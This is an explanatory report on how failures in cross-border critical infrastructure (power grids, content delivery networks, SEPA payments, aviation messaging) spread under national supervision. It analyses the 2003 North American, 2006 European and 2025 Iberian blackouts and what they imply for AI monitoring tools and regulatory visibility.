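# How AI failures in power, telecoms, payments and logistics could spread across borders when oversight is national

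## Shared infrastructure, national supervisors and the place of AI

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would quickly harm a society, such as electricity, telecommunications, payments and transport. Supervision is mostly national, and each country has its own energy regulator, telecoms regulator, bank supervisor and aviation authority, with powers over the firms it licenses. But the services spread across borders decades ago. Power flows between countries over shared lines, a website in one country loads from servers in another, banks collect debts abroad, and one flight plan goes to every country on an aircraft's route. So a fault in one country can cut off people in another, whose authorities have no power over the firm or machine at fault and may not know it exists.

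Artificial intelligence is one more component of these services. The term "AI system" covers software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as demand-forecasting models, fraud classifiers, and agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Software that follows rules a programmer wrote is automation. Ordinary automation, human error and politics account for most of the cross-border failures on record, so it would be false to call those AI failures. They are still good evidence about how AI failures could spread, because a wrong number travels through a power grid or a payment network in the same way whether it came from a trained model or a spreadsheet.

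### How the four sectors cross borders

Countries in a synchronised electricity grid share a single frequency, which in continental Europe is 50 hertz (cycles per second). Transmission system operators, the companies that run the high-voltage networks, hold it there by keeping generation equal to consumption from second to second (balancing). If one country takes out more power than it puts in and nobody makes up the difference, the frequency falls everywhere from Spain to Türkiye.

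In early 2018, a political dispute between Serbian and Kosovar authorities left a gap in electricity supply that lowered the grid frequency across 25 countries. The average from mid-January was around 49.996 hertz, according to *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018), a press release from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. This was nowhere near dangerous, since generators disconnect themselves only at 47.5 hertz, but some oven clocks and heating timers keep time by counting cycles, and those ran slow. A shortfall of 0.004 hertz in 50 is 80 parts per million, or about 346 seconds over the fifty or so days to early March, which matches the delay of nearly six minutes that ENTSO-E announced. The missing energy came to 113 gigawatt-hours, an average gap of less than 100 megawatts, or roughly the output of one small power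 station. The shared area has grown since then, with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joining in 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *From Baltic synchronisation to grid innovation* (2026).

On the internet, the shared infrastructure is often a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of its customers' websites on servers in many countries and answers each visitor from a nearby one. Someone in Lisbon who opens a Brazilian newspaper may get the page from a server in Lisbon run by a Californian company. The company also screens the traffic for attacks. It can send new settings and filter rules to its servers worldwide within minutes or less, so a faulty file can reach every country about that quickly.

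A direct debit lets a merchant pull money from a customer's account with the customer's prior consent. Under SEPA, the common scheme for euro payments, a gym in Austria can collect its fee from an account in Spain. The gym sends the collection to its own bank, a clearing system passes it on, and the Spanish bank debits the customer, normally without checking with anyone first. The Spanish bank acts on an instruction that other companies' systems created and checked in Austria, where the Spanish supervisor has little power.

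Aviation relies on shared messages. Before a flight from Dublin to Athens, the airline files a single plan that lists the route. Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, checks the plan centrally and sends it to the control centres along the way, whose computers must all interpret the same message. Air cargo carriers similarly send customs authorities a description of the goods before loading them abroad, so a faulty record can hold up a pallet on another continent.

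### Cascades and common-mode failures

A cascade is a series of failures in which each causes the next. When a power line fails, its load shifts at once to neighbouring lines. If one of those was already near its limit, it fails too, and the remaining lines carry still more. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* defines a cascade by this compounding, in which each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. A blackout that starts this way can then disable transport, communications and water supply.

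In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, design or model, not because one system's failure causes another's. Suppose four banks in four countries buy the same fraud filter, and the supplier ships a faulty update overnight. In the morning all four start refusing legitimate payments, and cutting the connections between the banks would not help any of them.

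Cascades and common-mode failures therefore need different remedies. Engineers contain cascades with spare capacity, switches that cut off a failing region, and quick warnings to its neighbours. Useful measures against a common-mode failure include a backup from a different supplier, updates that go to a few sites first, and an easy way back to the previous version. Extra copies of the same system help much less than one might expect. If three copies each fail independently on one day in a hundred, all three fail together on one day in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If they also share one component that fails on one day in a thousand, the chance of losing all three on a given day rises to roughly 0.001 + 0.000001. That is about a thousand times higher, and a fourth or fifth copy would barely reduce it.

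The remedies sometimes conflict. Links to neighbouring grids let a country borrow power when its own plant fails, but cascades spread along those links too. Sending a security fix to every server at once closes the hole everywhere, though a faulty fix would also reach every server. One kind of failure can also trigger the other. If the same forecasting model underestimates demand in five countries on the same cold evening, all five will seek reserves that their neighbours no longer have.

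For a supervisor, the practical difference is that stopping a cascade and preventing a common-mode failure require different information. To stop a cascade, a control room needs to know the current state of the neighbouring network, which is why ENTSO-E (2025) asked the European Commission to support near-real-time data exchange across the electricity system. Preventing a common-mode failure requires someone to have a list, long before anything goes wrong, of which operators use which systems.

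With AI, even that list may not be enough. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish the failure of one widely adopted model from the failure of different models at the same time because their makers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. An inventory of suppliers would reveal a shared model, but it would miss similar models because it would show no link between the institutions using them. Hacker and colleagues also trace the idea of systemic risk to finance, where a much-cited definition describes a cascade of losses along a chain of institutions. They argue that the older formulations do not fully capture the common exposures that AI and large platforms create.

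### What AI does in each sector

A useful distinction is whether a person reads an AI system's output before it takes effect. Most forecasts go to a person first. A classifier, which sorts cases into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud", may send its result to an analyst or straight to the machine that blocks the payment.

Most AI in the electricity sector is used for forecasting and inspection. ETIP SNET (2026), a European forum for grid research, lists better forecasts of renewable output, predictive maintenance, and demand response, or getting customers to shift their consumption to easier hours. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, found American utilities using AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand. Real-time control without a human remains rare because of the security, regulatory and operational risks, according to Verdantix's *Market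 Insight* on grid operations. The controllers that already adjust power stations every few seconds without human approval follow fixed rules. This may change. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes a US Department of Energy programme, the Genesis Mission, that pays for AI tools to support grid operators in real time. ENTSO-E's overview, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, names dispatch, the choice of how much each plant produces, as a main use of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward.

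Telecoms and internet companies have probably gone furthest in letting models act alone, because attacks arrive faster than anyone could approve a response. Content delivery networks use classifiers to score incoming requests for signs of a bot, then block or admit each one within milliseconds based on its score. Mobile operators also use models to forecast traffic, spot faults and power down idle radio equipment at night. According to official Saudi figures reported in Arab News' *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* (2026), 61.1% of information and communications firms use AI, the highest share of any sector.

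Finance has the best numbers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, published a survey on 26 October 2026 with answers from 196 firms. As reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators cautioned against direct comparison because the respondents and the scope had changed. The questions on agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

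| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents of some kind | 80% |
| Use them to support human decisions | 80% |
| Let them carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Let them act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Give them broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year.

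Other counts differ widely. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The second figure is most likely so high because it includes the limited kinds of autonomy that the British regulators counted separately. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* quotes a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of financial and real-estate firms used AI at all. Larger firms adopt AI more than twice as often as small ones, so the results depend heavily on which firms are surveyed.

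The 2% counts only agents, so it also leaves out other AI that acts unsupervised in payments. A fraud classifier makes no plans, and most people would not consider it an agent, but it can refuse a card payment without anyone approving the decision. Such classifiers are common, with fraud detection appearing at 58% among the uses of AI that financial firms reported in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

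Of the four sectors, transport has the least data. Hauliers, ports and airlines use models to predict arrival times, plan routes and forecast demand, and customs services use them to choose which consignments to inspect. Human controllers still give aircraft their instructions. In the EU, 11.2% of transport and storage firms used AI in 2024, against 13.5% of all firms, according to Eurostat figures in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). The Saudi figure for the same sector in 2025 was 44.4%. Some of that gap must come from the one-year difference and from how each statistics office asks the question. Both offices count any use of AI, so a freight company that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that routes its whole fleet with a model.

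In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI and infrastructure now depend on each other. Grids, transport and communications increasingly need AI, and AI needs data centres, power, water and telecoms. They also expect AI to displace staff, which would leave fewer chances for a person to step in. They contrast a bank, where a failed model might mean an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where the lights might go out. The bank example seems too mild, because it fits one bank and one customer much better than a filter that screens a large share of a continent's payments.

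### Regulatory visibility and the border

Regulatory visibility is what an authority is entitled to know, and in practice knows, about a system and its failures. The entitlement usually comes from a licence. The home supervisor, which licenses the firm, can demand documents, send inspectors and impose fines. The host supervisor, in another country where the firm does business, has narrower powers. Within the EU it often has to go through the home supervisor, because a financial licence from one member state lets a firm operate in the others. Firms also tend to be required to report failures to their home supervisor, under its rules and deadlines. People in another country may suffer most of the damage while their own supervisor has no right to a report. Bank supervisors are also bound by professional secrecy and share confidential information abroad only where a law or an agreement allows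 it.

Suppliers make this harder because a cloud or software company may hold no financial or energy licence anywhere. Authorities in some places can bring such a firm under oversight by designating it a critical third-party provider, a technology supplier on which many regulated firms depend. The British survey shows why such powers are needed. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. If one supplier's update broke the filters at banks in London, Milan and Warsaw, each of the three supervisors would see one bank in trouble and have some reason to blame that bank.

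Authorities also depend on what the firms themselves know. Only 24% of firms in the British survey claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In the power sector, an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why, and a reporting law cannot obtain information that a utility never recorded.

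Authorities have started to examine the use of AI, each within its own jurisdiction. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. In December 2025, Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre published a first overview of how local grid companies are implementing the EU's AI Act. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, examined the problem of AI agents at different institutions responding to similar information in its November 2026 assessment, reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Its survey covers firms in the United Kingdom, but the agents those firms meet in the market may well belong to someone in New York or Frankfurt.

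The EU's AI Act may single out the wrong AI models for attention. A general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that such a threshold can miss a smaller system deep inside critical infrastructure while catching a huge model that society hardly relies on.

### Four questions to ask of a failure

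Cross-border failures differ so much that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. Where did the failure begin? The place where people noticed it is often somewhere else.
2. How did it cross the border: through a physical link, through data or an instruction that another system accepted, or through a component that both sides shared?
3. Who could see what, and when? This covers operators as well as authorities. In the North American blackout of 2003, which cut power to around 50 million people, the cascade surprised the grid's managers, and Bondank and Chester note that the causes became clear only when a task force studied the event afterwards.
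4. Did AI take part, and if it did not, would it have changed the outcome? The opening half is a matter of record. The rest is a judgement, and it can go in either direction, since a model might have caught the fault or made it worse.

The slow clocks of 2018 show that a problem can be easier to detect than to fix. The failure began with Serbia and Kosovo and crossed borders because the countries' grids shared a frequency. Swissgrid in Switzerland and Amprion in Germany were responsible for monitoring that frequency, and anyone could read it on a public website. But nobody in the grid had power over the two governments. ENTSO-E appealed to politicians in March. When the trouble returned in July, it could only add that sanctions were possible, according to ANSA's *Again delays for Europe clocks due to Serbia-Kosovo dispute* (2018). AI played no part in the failure, and a better forecast would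 not have settled the dispute.

A case from January 2019 gives a different answer to the fourth question. On 10 January the frequency in the same grid fell to 49.8 hertz for nine seconds, the largest deviation since 2006. ENTSO-E (2019) traced the drop to two overlapping causes. One was a large deviation of the predictable kind that comes with changes in the generation schedule. The other was a frozen measurement on four lines between Germany and Austria, which had been disturbing the frequency since the day before. Reserves across the continent responded and nobody lost power. Here too the fault was in ordinary equipment. A model trained to spot implausible readings might well have flagged it, but so might a simple rule that raises an alarm when the flow on a live power line stops changing. An AI controller that acted on the frozen reading would have done no better than the existing equipment.

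## The blackouts of 2003 and 2006: control rooms without a view of neighbouring grids

The largest blackout in North American history began on 14 August 2003, when power lines in Ohio touched trees. It cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. About 50 million people were affected. Some had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The two governments investigated together, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon's events almost to the second. The programs that failed were ordinary automation, not AI, and people made most of the mistakes.

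### Two failed views of one grid

FirstEnergy, a utility, ran the grid in northern Ohio. Its regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), monitored 37 control areas between Manitoba and Kentucky. Neither had a working view of the grid that afternoon.

MISO relied on a state estimator, software that fits live measurements to a mathematical model of the grid. A second program used the result to work out what would happen if any one line or power station failed. At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements, because the model still showed a disconnected line as live. An analyst turned off the automatic five-minute run, fixed the error, forgot to turn the run back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at around 14:40, but the estimator failed again because a line in southern Ohio had hit a tree at 14:02. The line was in the area of another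 coordinator, PJM, and MISO's model received no automatic updates about it. MISO's operators insisted that the line was in service, and nobody phoned PJM to check until about 15:30. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

FirstEnergy's alarm program delivered its last valid alarm at 14:14. It stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until the buffers overflowed. The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes reach the same data at the wrong moment. At 14:41 the server failed, and the system moved everything, including the stalled program, to a backup machine, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08, saw from the diagnostics that every expected process was running, and thought the job was done, but the alarms were still frozen. The technicians had not told the control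 room about the server failures, and they did not ask whether the alarms had come back.

Until 15:05 the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then FirstEnergy began to lose its main lines:

| Time | Line lost | Load, as share of emergency rating | What the control rooms knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | FirstEnergy had no alarm. MISO found the loss in its logs that evening. |
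| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | FirstEnergy had no alarm. MISO noticed an overload and phoned at 15:36. |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% | American Electric Power (AEP), which owned the other end, phoned at 15:45. |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star | over 120% | PJM had phoned about an overload at 15:56. FirstEnergy could not confirm it. |

The first three lines hit trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Under the industry's N-1 rule, a grid must be able to lose any single element without a cascade, and after a loss its operators have 30 minutes to restore that margin. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so even a prompt operator would have had little time. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the wider blackout.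 That is about one fortieth of the demand eventually lost.

The loss of Sammis–Star set off the cascade. Protective relays, which disconnect faulty lines, respond to high current combined with low voltage. A severe overload produces the same readings as a short circuit, so relays disconnected lines that had no fault, and the power surged elsewhere. Within seven minutes the blackout had spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and into Ontario, and more than 508 generating units had shut down. Most of Quebec kept its power because it is connected to its neighbours by direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily. However, such links cannot supply instant help when a province loses a power station.

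### Why the operators did nothing

FirstEnergy's computers went on collecting mostly valid data all afternoon and sending it to MISO and AEP, while FirstEnergy's own operators thought their grid was healthy. The operators' paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and screens that normally refreshed within three seconds may have taken up to 59 seconds while both servers were down. The operators could still have found the lines that were out of service by paging through the displays one by one, but they relied on alarms so that they didn't have to watch everything at once. When no alarm sounded, they concluded that nothing had happened.

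FirstEnergy's operators then relied on that conclusion to discount warnings from callers. AEP called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarm and so saw no problem, and a minute later AEP's own staff dismissed their readings as a "fluke". The Perry nuclear plant phoned three times about voltage swings. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator finally told the technicians that the computers were not updating. Even at 15:56, after PJM's warning, FirstEnergy's staff still thought the trouble was in the neighbouring grid, saying "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

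The neighbouring control rooms had only partial information. MISO received the signals from the switches at the ends of the first failed line, but its operators would have had to look up which line those switches belonged to. PJM and MISO had no joint procedure for problems near their shared boundary. They also used a lower limit for Sammis–Star than FirstEnergy did (950 megavolt-amperes in normal use, against 1,310), and the task force could not establish why. FirstEnergy did not warn the systems around it, and MISO did not alert the other regional coordinators, one of which ran Ontario's grid.

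The investigators did not discuss AI, but their account has fairly direct implications for AI monitoring tools. A tool that sends an alert only when something is wrong is silent both when all is well and when it has stopped working. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal sent at fixed intervals whose absence triggers a separate alarm. FirstEnergy's system had none. Even a heartbeat might not have been enough, since at 15:08 the diagnostics showed every process running while the alarms were not working. A better test is to feed in a fake fault at regular intervals and check that the alarm sounds.

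An AI tool can also fail in a way that is harder to catch. When MISO's state estimator was given a wrong line status, it could not reach a valid solution, so a person who looked could tell that something was wrong. A trained model will usually return a plausible score even when readings are frozen or the grid is in a condition unlike anything in its training data, so the operator sees what looks like normal operation. Testing with fake faults helps only as far as they resemble real ones. The best safeguard is probably a second source of information that shares neither software nor data with the first. The task force asked for something close to that when it called for wall maps of the grid with data feeds independent of the main control system.

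More scepticism among operators might not help much. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one operator told investigators that the latest failure did not surprise him. Operators would presumably check an AI tool with a better record even less. But a model running on separate machines and using FirstEnergy's data, which was still valid, could have flagged the first dead line an hour before the cascade. A simple alarm rule could have done the same, as it could have for the frozen measurement of January 2019.

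### The river Ems, 4 November 2006

The instruments worked in the European blackout of 2006. A shipyard wanted to take a cruise ship down the river Ems to the North Sea, and the German transmission system operator E.ON Netz first had to switch off a high-voltage line over the river. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association that then coordinated continental Europe's transmission system operators, E.ON Netz had planned the switch-off for 01:00 on 5 November. The neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, had checked the plan, and cross-border trade was due to fall during those hours to allow for the switch-off.

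On 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the schedule forward by three hours. E.ON Netz agreed, but left the change out of the forecast it sent to the other operators that evening and told RWE and TenneT only at 19:00 on 4 November. By then the trading rules no longer allowed a cut in cross-border flows. At about 21:30 both neighbours confirmed that their own grids would be secure, though heavily loaded, and consented. E.ON Netz calculated the flows with the line off, but not what would happen if another line failed. Its staff judged from experience that the grid would cope.

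The weak point was a line between E.ON Netz and RWE whose two ends had different protection settings. E.ON's end would disconnect at 3,000 amperes and RWE's at 2,100, and E.ON's dispatchers did not take the lower figure into account. RWE said it had supplied the setting in 2003, and it mentioned the settings again by phone that evening. At 22:10, with the line close to its limit, E.ON Netz joined two sections of a substation to reduce the load on the line. The dispatchers expected the current to fall by about 80 amperes, but simulations afterwards showed that it rose by 67. The line disconnected two seconds after the switching, and 15 seconds after that the grid had split into three.

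The western part, from Portugal to Slovenia, lost about 9,000 megawatts of imports, and its frequency dropped from 50 to about 49 hertz. Many small generators, including most of the area's wind farms, then disconnected, which made the shortage worse. Automatic equipment cut off about 17,000 megawatts of demand to stop the frequency falling. More than 15 million households lost power. Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself* (2006), a news report from the following fortnight, put the figure at over 10 million people. The north-east had a surplus, which pushed its frequency up to 51.4 hertz. Operators rejoined the three parts within 38 minutes and restored normal supply within two hours, but some local companies reconnected customers without knowing that the grid had split.

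UCTE blamed the missing N-1 check and poor coordination, and Agence Europe reported that E.ON put the failure down to "errors of human assessment". ERGEG, the European regulators' group, examined the rules behind the error in *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007). Some operators ran the N-1 calculation routinely, while E.ON Netz left the decision to its control room. ERGEG thought the calculation could have shown that the switch-off was unsafe, so staff could have prevented the blackout without AI by running an existing program with the neighbour's correct settings. Each neighbour that checked its own grid found no problem, but the danger was on the line between two of them.

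### Binding rules in North America, regional centres in Europe

In 2003 North America already had a cross-border rule-maker, NERC, an industry body dating from the 1960s. NERC found seven violations of its standards in the events of 14 August but had no power to punish them. The companies it oversaw funded it through regional councils, and it had no standard for keeping trees away from lines. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties, in both countries.

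A bill was already before Congress but did not become law until August 2005. The US federal energy regulator recognised NERC as the standard-setter in July 2006, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. Some work went faster, and a year after the blackout the two governments published a list of measures already taken, which also named major challenges still ahead, according to the press release *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004).

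The American law could not bind Ontario. Electricity in Canada is mostly a provincial matter, so NERC needs recognition from the authorities in each province, who decide how its standards become binding there. The standards are shared, but enforcement is national and provincial. This still fixes a good part of the 2003 problem, because an Ohio utility now has enforceable duties that Ontario's supply depends on, though Ontario's authorities cannot inspect that utility themselves.

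In September 2003, Italy's grid separated from its neighbours and suffered an almost complete blackout, as AEEG's *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) describes. ERGEG complained in 2007 that regulators had raised the same issues after that blackout and that nobody had properly dealt with them. UCTE's members had agreed by contract in 2005 to follow common rules, but the regulators still considered the system voluntary and said it left a "legal and regulatory gap". Each regulator could also demand information only from its own national operator, so their joint analysis of a continental failure depended on whatever the operators chose to supply.

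UCTE recommended common standards for regional coordination and a platform that would show every operator the state of the whole grid in real time. In 2008, groups of operators set up the first regional centres to run security calculations across several countries at once, the kind of check that nobody made in the Ems incident. EU law made such centres compulsory in 2017, and a 2019 regulation replaced them with regional coordination centres, due to start in July 2022. National operators still control the switches, but on some matters they must follow the centres' advice unless doing so would endanger their own grid. The centres were in place when the Iberian blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which a European expert panel later examined.

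National supervision can therefore be joined up after a disaster, at least in part. North America took just under four years to get binding rules, and Europe took more than a decade to make its centres compulsory. In both places, an earlier blackout had already exposed much of the problem. Experts had written recommendations after each major North American blackout since 1965, and the task force found several causes of the 2003 failure strikingly similar to the earlier ones. Both continents also had a head start because NERC and UCTE already existed, with members on both sides of the borders and technical rules that governments could make binding. Without such a body, governments would have to create one before they could give it any powers, which would probably take more than four years.

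## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an analysis of the official investigation. In its final report, published on 20 March 2026, a European expert panel called the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel did not identify AI as a cause. The peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid 24 seconds after the first large disconnection in Spain, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between their first lost line and the cascade in 2003.

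### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. The main Spanish and Portuguese grids run at a nominal 400 kilovolts, and relays disconnect power stations before the voltage rises far enough above that to damage equipment.

Whether voltage rises or falls depends mostly on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, the electric and magnetic fields of lines, motors and transformers store energy and release it many times a second. Reactive power, measured in megavars, is this back-and-forth flow of energy. It does no useful work, but a surplus raises the voltage nearby and a shortage lowers it. A high-voltage line's electric field produces an almost constant amount of reactive power, while its magnetic field absorbs more as the current rises, in proportion to the square of the current. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter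 as much but produces about as much as before, so the voltage rises.

The grid has to absorb the surplus reactive power. Power stations can do this while they generate, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid when needed. Distance matters much more for controlling voltage than for controlling frequency. A power station in Poland can help make up a shortage of generation in Spain, but reactive power travels poorly, so only equipment fairly close by can hold the voltage down.

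### The cascade

Power swung back and forth between parts of the grid from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Following a shared protocol for such oscillations, the Spanish and French operators reconnected lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The swings died down, but more lines were now sharing less power, so each carried less current and the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range.

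At 12:32, large wind and solar plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Smaller units dropped another 208 megawatts, some for reasons ENTSO-E's expert panel could not establish, and the net demand of local grids rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar units had switched off automatically. Voltage started to climb at many points on the grid. The times below come from ENTSO-E's briefing for journalists, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and Gouverneur's presentation of the panel's interim findings, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

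| Time | Seconds since first trip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of wind and solar power goes with it |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:18 | 21 | Until now, no generator in Portugal has disconnected |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
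| 12:33:21 | 24 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out |
| 12:33:24 | 27 | The direct-current link to France stops |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Each loss pushed the voltage higher at neighbouring plants, whose relays then disconnected them too. Klaus Kaschnitz of the Austrian operator APG, who co-led the panel, said the blackout could no longer be prevented after 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). An operator who noticed the Granada trip at once would have had 21 seconds to interpret it and respond.

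As an automatic last resort, grids use load shedding, in which relays cut off customers in steps as the frequency falls. This worked in western Europe in 2006. In Spain and Portugal it operated as designed but did not help, because the frequency fell only after the collapse could no longer be stopped. Load shedding also cannot lower voltage. It reduces the current on the lines and disconnects equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage can rise further and cause more plants to disconnect. Many of the circuits it cuts off now have solar panels, so generation is lost along with demand.

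Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the resistance to sudden changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide and ordinary solar plants do not. The panel simulated the event with significantly more inertia and found that Iberia would still have lost synchronism, according to a passage quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

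The automatic protection at the French border worked. Once Iberia had lost synchronism with the rest of the continental grid, relays disconnected the lines, and the disturbance beyond the peninsula was brief and limited to a small area of south-west France. The direct-current link, however, kept exporting power from Spain for about five seconds after the peninsula began to lose synchronism, because operators had put it on a fixed setting to calm the oscillations.

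### Settings, switches and national rules

The panel traced the blackout to several weaknesses that together left Spain unable to absorb enough reactive power. Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 megavars while generating 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 at 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high. Many of the plants were capable of more. Spain had required voltage-control capability for many years but had not used it, according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry. In a statement published by Strategic Energy Europe, industry associations said that the law had not allowed renewables to take part in voltage control. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

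Conventional power stations did have to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but several large ones met their required level less than 75% of the time. The rules set no response time and no penalty for falling short. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission system operator, said it had planned the day on the assumption that every plant would comply. It was also one plant short, because a unit in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then decided after a security assessment that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

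Shunt reactors could also have absorbed the surplus, but the operators had to switch them by hand. The operators had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage dipped, and by 12:32 only about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected. They did not have time to connect the rest.

Many power stations also disconnected from the grid too early. Some had relays set to disconnect them at voltages they were supposed to withstand, and some relays acted instantly, without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, within both countries' limits. The last control-room reading at one of the Badajoz substations was 434 kilovolts, just inside Spain's limit.

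Rooftop solar made things worse. Units below one megawatt are mostly unmonitored, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the local distribution companies could control them. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, showed units switching off as the transmission voltage rose. Grid operators would have seen this as a rise in demand. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel could not study these units in depth and is considering further work with manufacturers.

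National rules set the margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which power plants could lawfully disconnect. Portugal limited its 400-kilovolt grid to 420 kilovolts, the harmonised European ceiling, while Spain allowed temporary rises to 435. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they started operating, so at Spain's upper limit the margin was zero or 5 kilovolts. Under Portugal's limit, the same plants would have had a margin of 15 or 20 kilovolts. The lower limit is probably only part of the reason Portuguese generators stayed connected until 12:33:18, because the disconnections began in southern Spain and voltage problems are strongest near their source.

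Portugal stayed connected to the Spanish grid, and its own grid collapsed with Spain's. Portugal's regulator could not have changed the Spanish voltage limit, the fixed settings or the manual reactors. Maria da Graça Carvalho, the Portuguese energy minister, said that all the causes lay outside Portugal, and the Portuguese Government's *Blackout* (2026) said that the panel's report cleared the country of liability. Red Eléctrica declared that it "did not fail". Both the Government and Red Eléctrica went further than the report. The panel placed the start of the cascade in Spain but explicitly left liability to the national authorities.

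### Lost connections in Morocco and Greenland

Telecommunications failed more slowly than electricity. Portugal's internet traffic halved at once and within five hours was about 90% below its level of a week earlier, while Spain's fell by about 80%, according to data from Cloudflare's own content delivery network in *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain impacted* (2025). Mobile base stations in Portugal have batteries that last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. By the evening, more than one in three Portuguese mobile users had no service, according to an analysis of phone signals in GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*. Portugal's telecoms regulator found that the emergency number 112 was hard to reach from fixed lines but still worked wherever at least one mobile network did,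 Lusa (2025) reported.

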